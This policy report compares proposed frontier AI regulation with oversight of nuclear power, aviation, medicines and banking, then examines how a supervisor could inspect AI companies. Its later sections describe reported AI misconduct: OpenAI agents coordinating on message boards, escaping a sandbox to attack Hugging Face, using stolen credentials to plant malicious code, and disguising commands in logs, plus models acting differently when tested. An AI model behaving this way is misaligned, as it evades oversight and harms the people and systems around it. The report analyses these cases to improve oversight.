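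The committee's proposal would fill that gap, but a regulator concerned with human rights would also have to look at how employers, police forces and public services use AI. That would require different expertise from supervising a handful of developers. Parliament could start more narrowly by giving the AI Security Institute a legal right to test frontier models. Under such a law, Anthropic could not have withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute before a British release. But most frontier developers are American, so a British regulator's strongest threat would be to bar their models from a fairly small market.

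### Objections to a licensing regulator

The AI Office and the FRONTIER Act let a company proceed unless an official intervenes, whereas a licensing regulator would require it to get permission first. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, describes a particularly strict version. Developers would need one licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations and another for each application built on a licensed model. Large data centres would also need a licence, to prevent anyone from secretly training a model on rented computers.

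In September 2026, the G20 group of large economies endorsed principles against creating new regulators just for AI and in favour of using existing rules for each industry, according to Forkast. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that officials should not treat every new technology as an unprecedented problem. He is right that medical regulators should keep judging medical software, but no existing industry regulator is responsible for deciding whether a developer may train a more powerful general-purpose model. The European Union, a G20 member, already has an office for such models.

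Cost is a better objection, at least to ControlAI's version. Its data centre licence would apply above 10¹⁷ operations per second, which about a hundred advanced AI chips can reach. At that speed, it would take more than three years to train a model that needed a training licence. The rule would therefore cover many universities and small companies that pose little danger. The application licence would be broader still, although the regulator would automatically approve uses similar to ones it had already licensed. Congress could avoid most of this burden by requiring licences only for the largest training runs and using the FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests.

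A regulator might also not know which models to refuse. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that scientists cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. According to Common Dreams, they warn that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They were criticizing Amodei's plan, but the objection applies to any system that approves models one at a time.

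Supporters of licensing can answer that the developer should have to show that its model is safe. An official could then reject a model because the company's evidence of safety was inadequate, without having to show that the model was dangerous. ControlAI, for example, would require a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. But if Westover and Sheffield are right about the science, no honest developer could make that case for the most advanced models. Licensing would then amount to a pause, and its supporters should say so. If officials approved the models anyway, the public might trust the models more than the evidence justified.

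Officials could still refuse permission for reasons that auditors can already check, such as weak security or an unexplained escape, without having to predict everything the model might do.

### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is enough to schedule hearings and pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump remains president, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in each house. He told the United Nations in September that he would not "stifle growth" in AI.

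Any of the bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them for the next Congress to consider them.

The FRONTIER Act has the broadest support. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits. Trahan is now rewriting it. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reports and add audits of recursive self-improvement.

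Obernolte has not agreed to these changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would address the strongest complaint about the old one, that it would cancel state protections in exchange for a regulator that did not yet exist. But without Obernolte, its Republican co-author, the bill would be less likely to get the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

The American AI Security Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence less than two months before the end of the Congress. Gottheimer and Lawler would have to reintroduce the bill in January. Gottheimer has said he will judge the next Congress by whether the House can pass a good bill and work with senators to enact it.

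The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass under Republican control, and a presidential veto would still be a major obstacle. But its ideas are spreading among Democrats. Crowell & Moring reports that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency and a ban on both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the bill, plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

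OpenAI's blueprint and Amodei's outline are not bills. The bill closest to OpenAI's proposal for a permanent CAISI is H.R. 9363, which would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation by law, according to a House Science Committee draft (2026). Amodei's outline has no matching bill, but Trahan's planned audits of recursive self-improvement address one of Amodei's main concerns.

Democrats must also decide which committee will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they want to keep their authority over AI. The choice could affect which model succeeds, because the Energy and Commerce Committee already has the FRONTIER Act's approach before it, while a new panel might first reconsider whether the Commerce Department should supervise AI companies.

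## What can be learned from nuclear power, aviation, medicines and banking?

Most of the bills before Congress would give officials powers that American regulators have long held over reactors, aircraft, medicines and banks. These regulators differ in what a company must prove before it may operate, who checks the proof, and how closely inspectors watch afterwards. Each has had a well-documented failure, and people designing a supervisor for AI companies can probably learn more from those failures than from the regulators' powers.

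### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the United States. A company that wants to run a reactor must prove that it is safe by submitting an analysis of the design, the site, possible accidents and the equipment meant to contain them. NRC engineers check the analysis, and an independent committee of reactor specialists also reviews it. The company can apply for a construction permit first and an operating licence later, or for a combined licence that covers both. A company with a combined licence must show before start-up that it built what it had promised. The NRC also licenses the people who operate the plant, according to the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*.

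In 1986 the NRC set numerical safety goals for nuclear plants. An average person living near a plant should face a risk of sudden death from a reactor accident no greater than a thousandth of the risk from all other accidents. At the time, accidents killed about 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal was for a plant to add a risk of no more than about 5 in 10 million a year. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer. These goals guide the NRC's rules but do not decide individual licences.

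Reactor meltdowns are too rare for engineers to measure the risk directly, so they estimate it by listing the chains of events that could cause one and multiplying the probabilities along each chain. If a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling independently fails once in every 1,000 attempts, that chain should damage the core once in a million years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for all the chains together is one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With 95 reactors running, that would allow about one damaged core a century.

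In the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and turned down the emergency cooling. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had misread a similar fault without serious damage, and nobody had passed on a clear warning to Three Mile Island. The accident released little radiation and had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, but it led to sweeping changes in operator training, control room design and emergency planning. Plants must now notify the NRC immediately of serious events, according to its *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance*.

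After the accident, the NRC also made resident inspectors, who work at the plant every day, a permanent presence at all commercial plants. It had started placing them at some plants in 1978, and by December 1980 it had filled 94 per cent of the posts it wanted. Each plant has at least two residents. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch repairs and tests, and check that the company has fixed the problems it has found. Employees can bring safety concerns to them directly. To keep residents independent, the NRC discourages them from socialising with plant staff, makes them disclose earlier relationships, and moves them on after seven years at most.

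The NRC (2026) expects changes it approved in March to cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, although every plant will keep its resident inspectors. One engineering inspection that used to take about 175 hours every year will happen every third year, according to NRC slides. The agency is also losing staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

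The NRC justifies the lighter inspections partly by the industry's consistently strong safety performance. That may be a good reason to inspect reactors less, but AI developers have no comparable safety record. The cuts also follow a presidential order and a law passed by Congress, so even a well-established supervisor can lose inspection hours when politicians want an industry to grow faster.

### Aviation and the 737 MAX

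An aircraft manufacturer needs three kinds of approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer must show through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets the FAA's rules. For an airliner, any failure that would cause a crash must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours.

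The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a design, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents with this authority reported undue pressure.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight, but some FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not learn of it. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what pilots had to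 learn about the aircraft.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered the MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. That December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing total deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

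Only the FAA can issue an aircraft's safety certificate, but only Boeing employees had checked much of the evidence behind the 737 MAX's. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites aviation as an industry that requires independent certification instead of taking manufacturers' word that their products are safe. An AI law worded like aviation's could leave the developer's staff doing most of the inspecting.

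Congress kept delegation after the crashes but tightened the rules. A December 2020 law gave the FAA a say over which employees may act for it, barred managers from interfering with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. This was a sensible compromise, since the FAA could not have hired thousands of aircraft engineers quickly. An AI supervisor would face the same shortage of qualified staff and would probably have to delegate too. The MAX crashes show that it should at least have its own staff assess the riskiest systems, and require developers to report any change that makes an approved system more powerful.

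The United States also separates regulating aircraft from investigating accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the country and takes part in many investigations abroad. It cannot write rules or fine anyone, but it can recommend changes, and the Department of Transportation must reply to its recommendations. People suing for damages cannot use the Board's conclusions as evidence, which makes it easier for the companies involved to cooperate.

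In 1974 Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, so the NTSB is free to criticise the FAA. It did so after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX over Oregon in January 2024. The investigators found that Boeing's workers had left out four bolts, and blamed both Boeing's poor oversight of its factory and the FAA's failure to act effectively on repeated problems there. An FAA inquiry might have found the missing bolts, but it would have been less likely to blame the FAA.

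AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. The researchers who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack were there because the company let them in. If an AI regulator had known about the agents in June and done nothing, it would be a poor choice to investigate the attack in July.

### Medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls how many people a new drug can reach at each stage. The company first tests the drug in laboratories and on animals, then sends the FDA its results and a plan for human trials. It can start the trials 30 days later unless the FDA objects. A phase 1 trial usually gives the drug to fewer than 100 people to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and looks for signs that the drug works. In phase 3, usually with several hundred to a few thousand patients, the company compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.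 The company runs and pays for these trials, and FDA reviewers then examine the data. Since 1962, companies have had to show that a new drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe.

Drug companies pay fees that help the FDA hire reviewers. In return, the agency aims to finish most standard reviews within 10 months of accepting an application and urgent ones within six. If it misses the deadline, the company still can't sell the drug. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, a developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline. Drug companies can proceed without a response from officials only for the first trials, when few people are exposed. An AI law could similarly let a developer begin a small, closely watched trial after 30 days without a response, but require a decision before the developer releases the model to millions of people.

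Deadlines can also lower the quality of a decision. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data. Their finding is a reason to be wary of a 30-day review for a product that reviewers understand less well than a drug, although it does not prove that the FDA's reviewers rushed.

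Even a careful trial can miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a one in four chance of including even one case. The FDA therefore continues to collect evidence after approval. Manufacturers must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, doctors and patients can report them too, and the agency searches insurance records for patterns of side effects. It also inspects factories.

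The painkiller Vioxx shows what can happen when a regulator sees a warning but lacks the power to act on it quickly. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999. The following year, a large trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking it as among those taking an older painkiller. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that the older drug was protecting people's hearts. The FDA could not order a new label, so it had to negotiate one with Merck, which took until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and require further studies.

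### Banking and Silicon Valley Bank

Opening a bank requires a charter from a federal or state authority, and usually approval for deposit insurance. The founders must show that they have enough money, competent managers and a realistic business plan. Supervisors then monitor the whole company for as long as it exists, though they approve few of its individual decisions. Supervising AI companies would be more like this than like approving a single aircraft or drug.

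The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, shares bank supervision with other agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work more or less permanently, often in the bank's offices. They can read internal documents and question staff. They rate each bank from one to five on its capital, loans and other assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes. The ratings are secret because news of a bad one could make customers rush to withdraw their money.

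Large banks also undergo stress tests. The Federal Reserve describes an imaginary recession, with high unemployment and falling house prices, and calculates how much each bank would lose. A bank must hold enough capital, its owners' money, to absorb those losses. The test results are public, unlike the ratings.

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and requested another $100 billion for 10 March, the day regulators closed the bank.

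Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, led by its vice chair, Michael Barr. Its examiners had not seen how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, but they had found many of the problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, which was still not ready when the bank failed.

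Barr's review attributed the delay partly to Congress, which had relaxed the rules for banks of this size in 2018, and partly to a change in attitude at the Federal Reserve. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The stress test would not have helped, because Silicon Valley Bank did not have to take one until 2024 and the 2022 scenario was a recession in which interest rates stayed low.

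The examiners had excellent access, but the bank still failed. Evaluators embedded in an AI company could similarly spend months collecting evidence that a model's security was weak while the developer trained its successor. The FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk" standard would make this more likely, because staff may keep gathering evidence that a case meets the standard instead of sending the case forward.

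### How large are these regulators?

The table compares their resources. The NRC figures are from the agency's enacted budget for fiscal year 2026. The other figures are approximate and date from 2024, before the Trump administration reduced staff across much of the federal government. The banking row uses the OCC because, unlike the Federal Reserve, it exists mainly to supervise banks.

| Regulator | Staff | Annual budget | What it supervises |
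|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2,802 | $971.5 million | 95 power reactors, as well as fuel plants and users of radioactive material |
| FAA, aviation safety branch | Over 7,000 | About $1.7 billion | One US maker of large airliners, dozens of major airlines and many smaller firms |
| Food and Drug Administration | Nearly 20,000 | About $7 billion | Almost 5,000 drug-manufacturing sites, as well as food, medical devices and tobacco |
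| OCC | About 3,500 | About $1.2 billion | Just over 1,000 banks |

These totals cover very different jobs, so they are only a rough guide to what an AI supervisor would need. The NRC's programme for operating reactors is a narrower and more useful comparison. It has 1,380 staff, or about 14 per power reactor, though they also oversee some smaller facilities. At the same ratio, a supervisor for the six companies that signed the White House Accord would have fewer than 90 people. That is probably too few, because a reactor changes little from year to year, while an AI company may be training one model, testing a second and selling several others. But even with three or four times as many staff, it would be a small agency by federal standards.

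### Where the comparison holds

Frontier AI, like nuclear power and airliner manufacturing, has only a few companies to supervise. Officials can learn how each one works, and a rule can be strict without burdening thousands of businesses. The possible harm is also large enough to justify the cost of supervision. The Lion Air crash killed 189 people, well above California's threshold for an AI catastrophe. However, the evidence of danger is weaker for AI. Regulators know that reactors can melt down and aircraft can crash, whereas the worst forecasts about AI rest mainly on what models can do in tests and on arguments about what more capable ones might do.

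The argument for on-site inspectors is stronger because it does not depend on forecasts. An outside inspector at OpenAI might have agreed with the staff who let the test continue after the June alert. But an inspector who was based there, had seen the agents' message board discussed in May, and whose job did not depend on finishing the test would have had more reason to ask what the agents were doing on it. Employees could also have approached the inspector without breaking company rules about talking to outsiders.

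### Where it breaks down

Each of the older regulators has an accepted way to measure safety. The NRC estimates how often a reactor core will melt, the FAA limits how often a critical system may fail, the FDA compares patients in trials, and bank supervisors compare capital with possible losses. These measures are imperfect, but they give companies and regulators a shared basis for argument, whereas AI developers and their critics do not agree on what to measure.

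Testing a model many times does not solve this. Suppose an evaluator tries 500 times to make a model help with a cyberattack and never succeeds. Statistically, the model could still help with as many as 0.6 per cent of similar requests, or up to 6,000 in a million. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a billion, the evaluator would need about three billion attempts, all unsuccessful. Even this calculation is too optimistic, because real attackers search for the requests that work.

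The FAA can't test an aircraft for billions of hours, so its engineers combine the known failure rates of separate parts and require backups for the critical ones. A trained AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which valves and drugs can't do.

Approval in aviation and nuclear power is also too slow for frontier AI. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012 and received it in 2017. Even under new rules meant to speed up reactor licensing, the most complex contested cases usually follow an 18-month schedule, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that the NRC has also proposed overhauling the licensing process itself. An AI developer may release several models in 18 months and change each of them within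 weeks, so a supervisor can't start from the beginning every time. It could approve the company's security and testing procedures in advance, then review only the changes that make a model more capable or give it more access to other systems. Somebody other than the developer should decide which changes count, for reasons shown by the history of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

A frontier model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as happened at Hugging Face. Nuclear licensing and drug trials are therefore better precedents than aviation, where the FAA can wait until a manufacturer wants to fly an aircraft, since it cannot crash before then. A company needs permission to build a reactor long before it sells any electricity, and a drug developer must go to the FDA before giving an experimental drug to the first volunteer. Amodei's proposal to assess risks before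 training, and again before internal use, follows similar logic.

AI also lacks a long record of accidents. Stanford's AI Index counted 149 harmful incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Williams and Scurrell, who consider these figures severe underestimates. The totals mix many kinds of harm, from deepfake fraud to unsafe advice for children, and do not show how often people used the systems safely. A supervisor therefore can't use them to calculate a rate like crashes per million flights.

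The lack of an accident record is a weaker reason to delay creating an AI supervisor than it looks, because a supervisor is best placed to collect that evidence. Nuclear regulators also started with little experience of accidents, and licensed reactors for years before they had good estimates of the risk. Their records improved because they made companies report events and then investigated them.

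### What researchers have made of the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many concern arms races, treaties or an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The works on domestic safety regulation are a newer and more optimistic group. Their recommendations include a single outside regulator with deep technical expertise, monitoring from development to deployment, and a list of reportable incidents that companies agree on in advance. Some would let private auditors check a company's governance and security but have public bodies run the most important model tests. One proposal would require developers to show, as nuclear operators do, that they had kept certain risks below preset thresholds.

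Hatz's main finding is that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they are very different. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for discussing dangerous competition. It also shows which policies failed, and it makes ambitious ideas easier to take seriously because governments once considered equally ambitious ones. Differences can also be informative. For example, inspectors can measure uranium but cannot track copied software in the same way, so some researchers have suggested monitoring the advanced chips that AI developers need.

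The review is good evidence of what researchers have proposed and why, but it does not show that nuclear-style regulation would make AI safer, because none of the proposals has a record of results. The selection also favours people who find the comparison helpful, because Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear experience and made recommendations for AI. It would therefore miss researchers who rejected the analogy and did not pursue it.

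### Bank-style buffers for AI

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, tries to turn the comparison with banking into a working system modelled on Basel III, the international rules written after the 2008 financial crisis. Those rules require a bank that takes greater risks to hold more capital. Mehta would similarly require a developer whose internal models pose greater risks to take more precautions, such as stronger isolation, fewer tools for the model, slower deployment or extra outside audits.

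Three scores would determine how much was necessary. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the effective computing power used to train the model, A is how independently the model can act, and R is how many people and other systems it can affect. A and R are both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has a C of 100, an A of 0.9 and an R of only 0.01 because it is in a sandbox. Its score is 0.9. If the developer connects it to many other systems and R rises to 0.5, the score rises to 45.

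The second score counts the hours experts spend trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for more if the testers are independent and have good access. In Mehta's provisional weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with only the public interface. This would discourage a company from claiming thorough testing after giving evaluators little access. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely when people try to trick it or give it long and unfamiliar tasks.

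Much of the scheme concerns the industry as a whole. If the same trick defeated the safeguards on two companies' models, a government coordinator could warn the other companies. Requirements would tighten when capabilities across the industry were advancing quickly and relax when progress slowed. Companies whose failure could affect many others would face stricter rules, as the most important banks do. An inspector who worked at only one developer could miss patterns across companies, so the scheme adds something that most of the plans for embedded evaluators lack.

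The Hugging Face attack exposes a weakness in the first score. OpenAI's agents were in a sandbox, so their official reach would have been low just before they escaped. Mehta partly anticipates this by setting a minimum R for very capable models and recalculating the score whenever a model's reach changes. But when a model escapes, its reach changes without the developer's permission and perhaps without the developer knowing, so the minimum would have to be high enough to allow for sandboxes that fail.

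Companies could also choose assumptions that lowered their scores. Banks have done this with their own risk models, so Basel's latest rules stop a bank's calculation of its risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of the result from a standard method. Mehta would similarly make developers publish a standard score beside their own and let outsiders audit both. This could expose favourable assumptions, but not a danger missing from both calculations. Silicon Valley Bank's main capital ratio was about 12 per cent at the end of 2022, well above the minimum, because the ratio did not count the falling value of most of the bank's bonds.

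Mehta shows that six banking rules can be translated into specific duties for AI developers, and acknowledges where the translation fails. AI has no balance sheet to audit, for instance, and no market that constantly prices a laboratory's risk. Mehta has not tested the scores on real models, so it is unknown whether a higher score means a more dangerous model. Mehta proposes to find out how well the system works through exercises in which one team simulates an attack, theft or escape and another responds. Until somebody runs them, a regulator could use the scores to decide which models to examine first, but should not treat a low score as permission to release a model.

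Governments can also step in after a bank fails. Two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the US government guaranteed all its deposits and the Federal Reserve offered emergency loans to other banks, which helped to stop the panic from spreading. Mehta points out that no authority could contain a dangerous AI system in a similar way once it had spread. An AI supervisor would therefore have to act earlier than a bank supervisor, and with less reliable measurements.

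## How would the supervisor see what happens inside the company?

To act early, a supervisor has to know what a company is doing long before the public can try a new model. Only the company can see its training plans, partly trained models and security logs. The table covers one model's life from start to finish.

| Stage | What there is to see | What a supervisor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned computing power, training data, safety plan | Whether the model is likely to be far more capable than the last one |
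| During training | Checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model), test scores, logs | Whether dangerous abilities or habits are appearing |
| Internal deployment | Who uses the model, which systems it can reach, how staff monitor it | Whether it could do damage inside the company or speed up work on its successor |
| Release | The final model, its safeguards, the company's own test results | How easily users could get dangerous help from it |
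| After an incident | Transcripts, network records, alerts, staff messages | What happened, who knew and when |

The most useful warnings can come from the early stages. METR notes that OpenAI's agents had begun using message boards during training. A supervisor that read the training logs could have learned of this weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal-only research model, which a supervisor would have missed if it tested only models due for release.

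### Testing the model itself

The simplest kind of access, black-box access, lets an evaluator send requests to a model and read its answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little, although most outside audits of private models at the time had nothing more. Queries can reveal a danger but cannot rule it out. With queries alone, it is also hard to tell which part of a system produced a result. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that screens its answers, and someone who stole the model could run it without the filter.

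Evaluators can avoid that problem by asking for a version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who had defeated them. They also need the commercial version to test how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

Access to the model's internals, or white-box access, allows much stronger tests. The evaluator can use the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a model produces while it processes a request, to calculate rather than guess which changes to a request would make a harmful answer more likely. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working with open models, whose internals they could see. An evaluator can also train the model further, and a small number of examples can be enough to restore abilities that the developer's training had suppressed.

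Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users by agreeing with their politics. An evaluator with black-box access can only try many conversations and look for flattery. With white-box access, the evaluator can check whether the model's activations differ between conservative and liberal users. If the activations don't differ, the model is very unlikely to be adjusting its answers to suit users' politics. This is better evidence than a long list of harmless replies. But the methods are still imperfect, and nobody can yet read a large model's internals thoroughly enough to certify that it is safe.

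*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Queries test the system that people will use, work on any design and carry less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper's argument, because the minimum may not be enough. Queries are a good way to check whether a product refuses dangerous requests, but they can't reliably confirm a developer's claim that the model lacks the ability to fulfil them.

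OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating an agreement to test each other's models through this kind of access, according to Fladgate. The agreement would cover only models already on sale, so neither company would learn what the other was using in its research department.

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

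### Documents, logs and staff

Some important facts can only be found outside the model. According to Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed in September 2026, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. An evaluator could not have found the fault by querying the model, and would have needed to read the incident records or talk to the engineers. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access, which also includes access to source code, training data and the company's own test results.

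Documents let an outsider check whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risks from automating its own research were low, and said publicly that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. The argument relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

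A supervisor can interview staff to understand a puzzling document or find out whether they disagree with the official account. Interviews are less reliable for measurement. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, which was studying the company at the time, gave these answers little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

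### What governments have obtained by agreement

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models under similar voluntary arrangements.

Under these agreements, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute received versions of some models without safeguards and details of how the safeguards worked, neither of which ordinary customers get.

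Companies have good reason to accept government testing, since skilled testers find faults that would embarrass them later. They are less willing when testing might delay a release or reveal something they want to keep private. According to Fladgate, most leading developers had cooperated with government testers for two years before Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has recommended giving the institute a basis in law. This would help only if the institute also gained powers like the EU's to demand information and access.

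### What METR could check at OpenAI

In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, outsiders could do far more than query a model. Before it began, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or hid their actions, and whether the test encouraged the attack.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to parts of OpenAI's own network. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs. They could therefore describe the agents' behaviour in detail but could not judge whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped it.

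The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, the company invited the team back twice and searched for any agent that had used the main message board. This produced almost 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The extra time also let the investigators correct a mistake. They had seen the word "PHASEONE" in many messages and thought it meant a stage of a project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, used mostly for one that had been instructing hundreds of others.

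The transcripts included the agents' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. The team also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. But it could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. It also could not search the company's systems itself, so it relied on OpenAI to find the data it asked for. OpenAI assured the team that the transcripts were complete and that the company had not edited them. METR saw no sign of redaction, although many transcripts were missing small parts for technical reasons.

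According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that a thorough investigation of this kind would need to include running every model involved, recreating similar situations, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. At OpenAI, METR interviewed staff and received most of the transcripts. Without access to the main model and its training data, it could not find out how the agents had acquired the behaviour or whether they would do something worse in another setting.

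There was also too much to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. Other agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. One summary did not make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. METR did not catch its AI assistants lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

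Some of the evidence was false. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained entries in which an agent had made one command look like another. These were small and obvious experiments, but an agent that did this well could mislead an inspector with full access to the logs. A supervisor should therefore require companies to keep records where their models cannot change them. METR argued in its October *Updates* that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

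OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR disclosed that it had considered whether its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced decisions during drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. A supervisor with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about discouraging companies, because it wouldn't need an invitation.

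### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's September essay, the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed putting evaluators inside companies before anything went wrong. This was the first of three steps, followed by common safety standards among the companies and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Before Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out their pledges on evaluators, they had to decide what the evaluators could see and publish.

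Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (its basic technical design), according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

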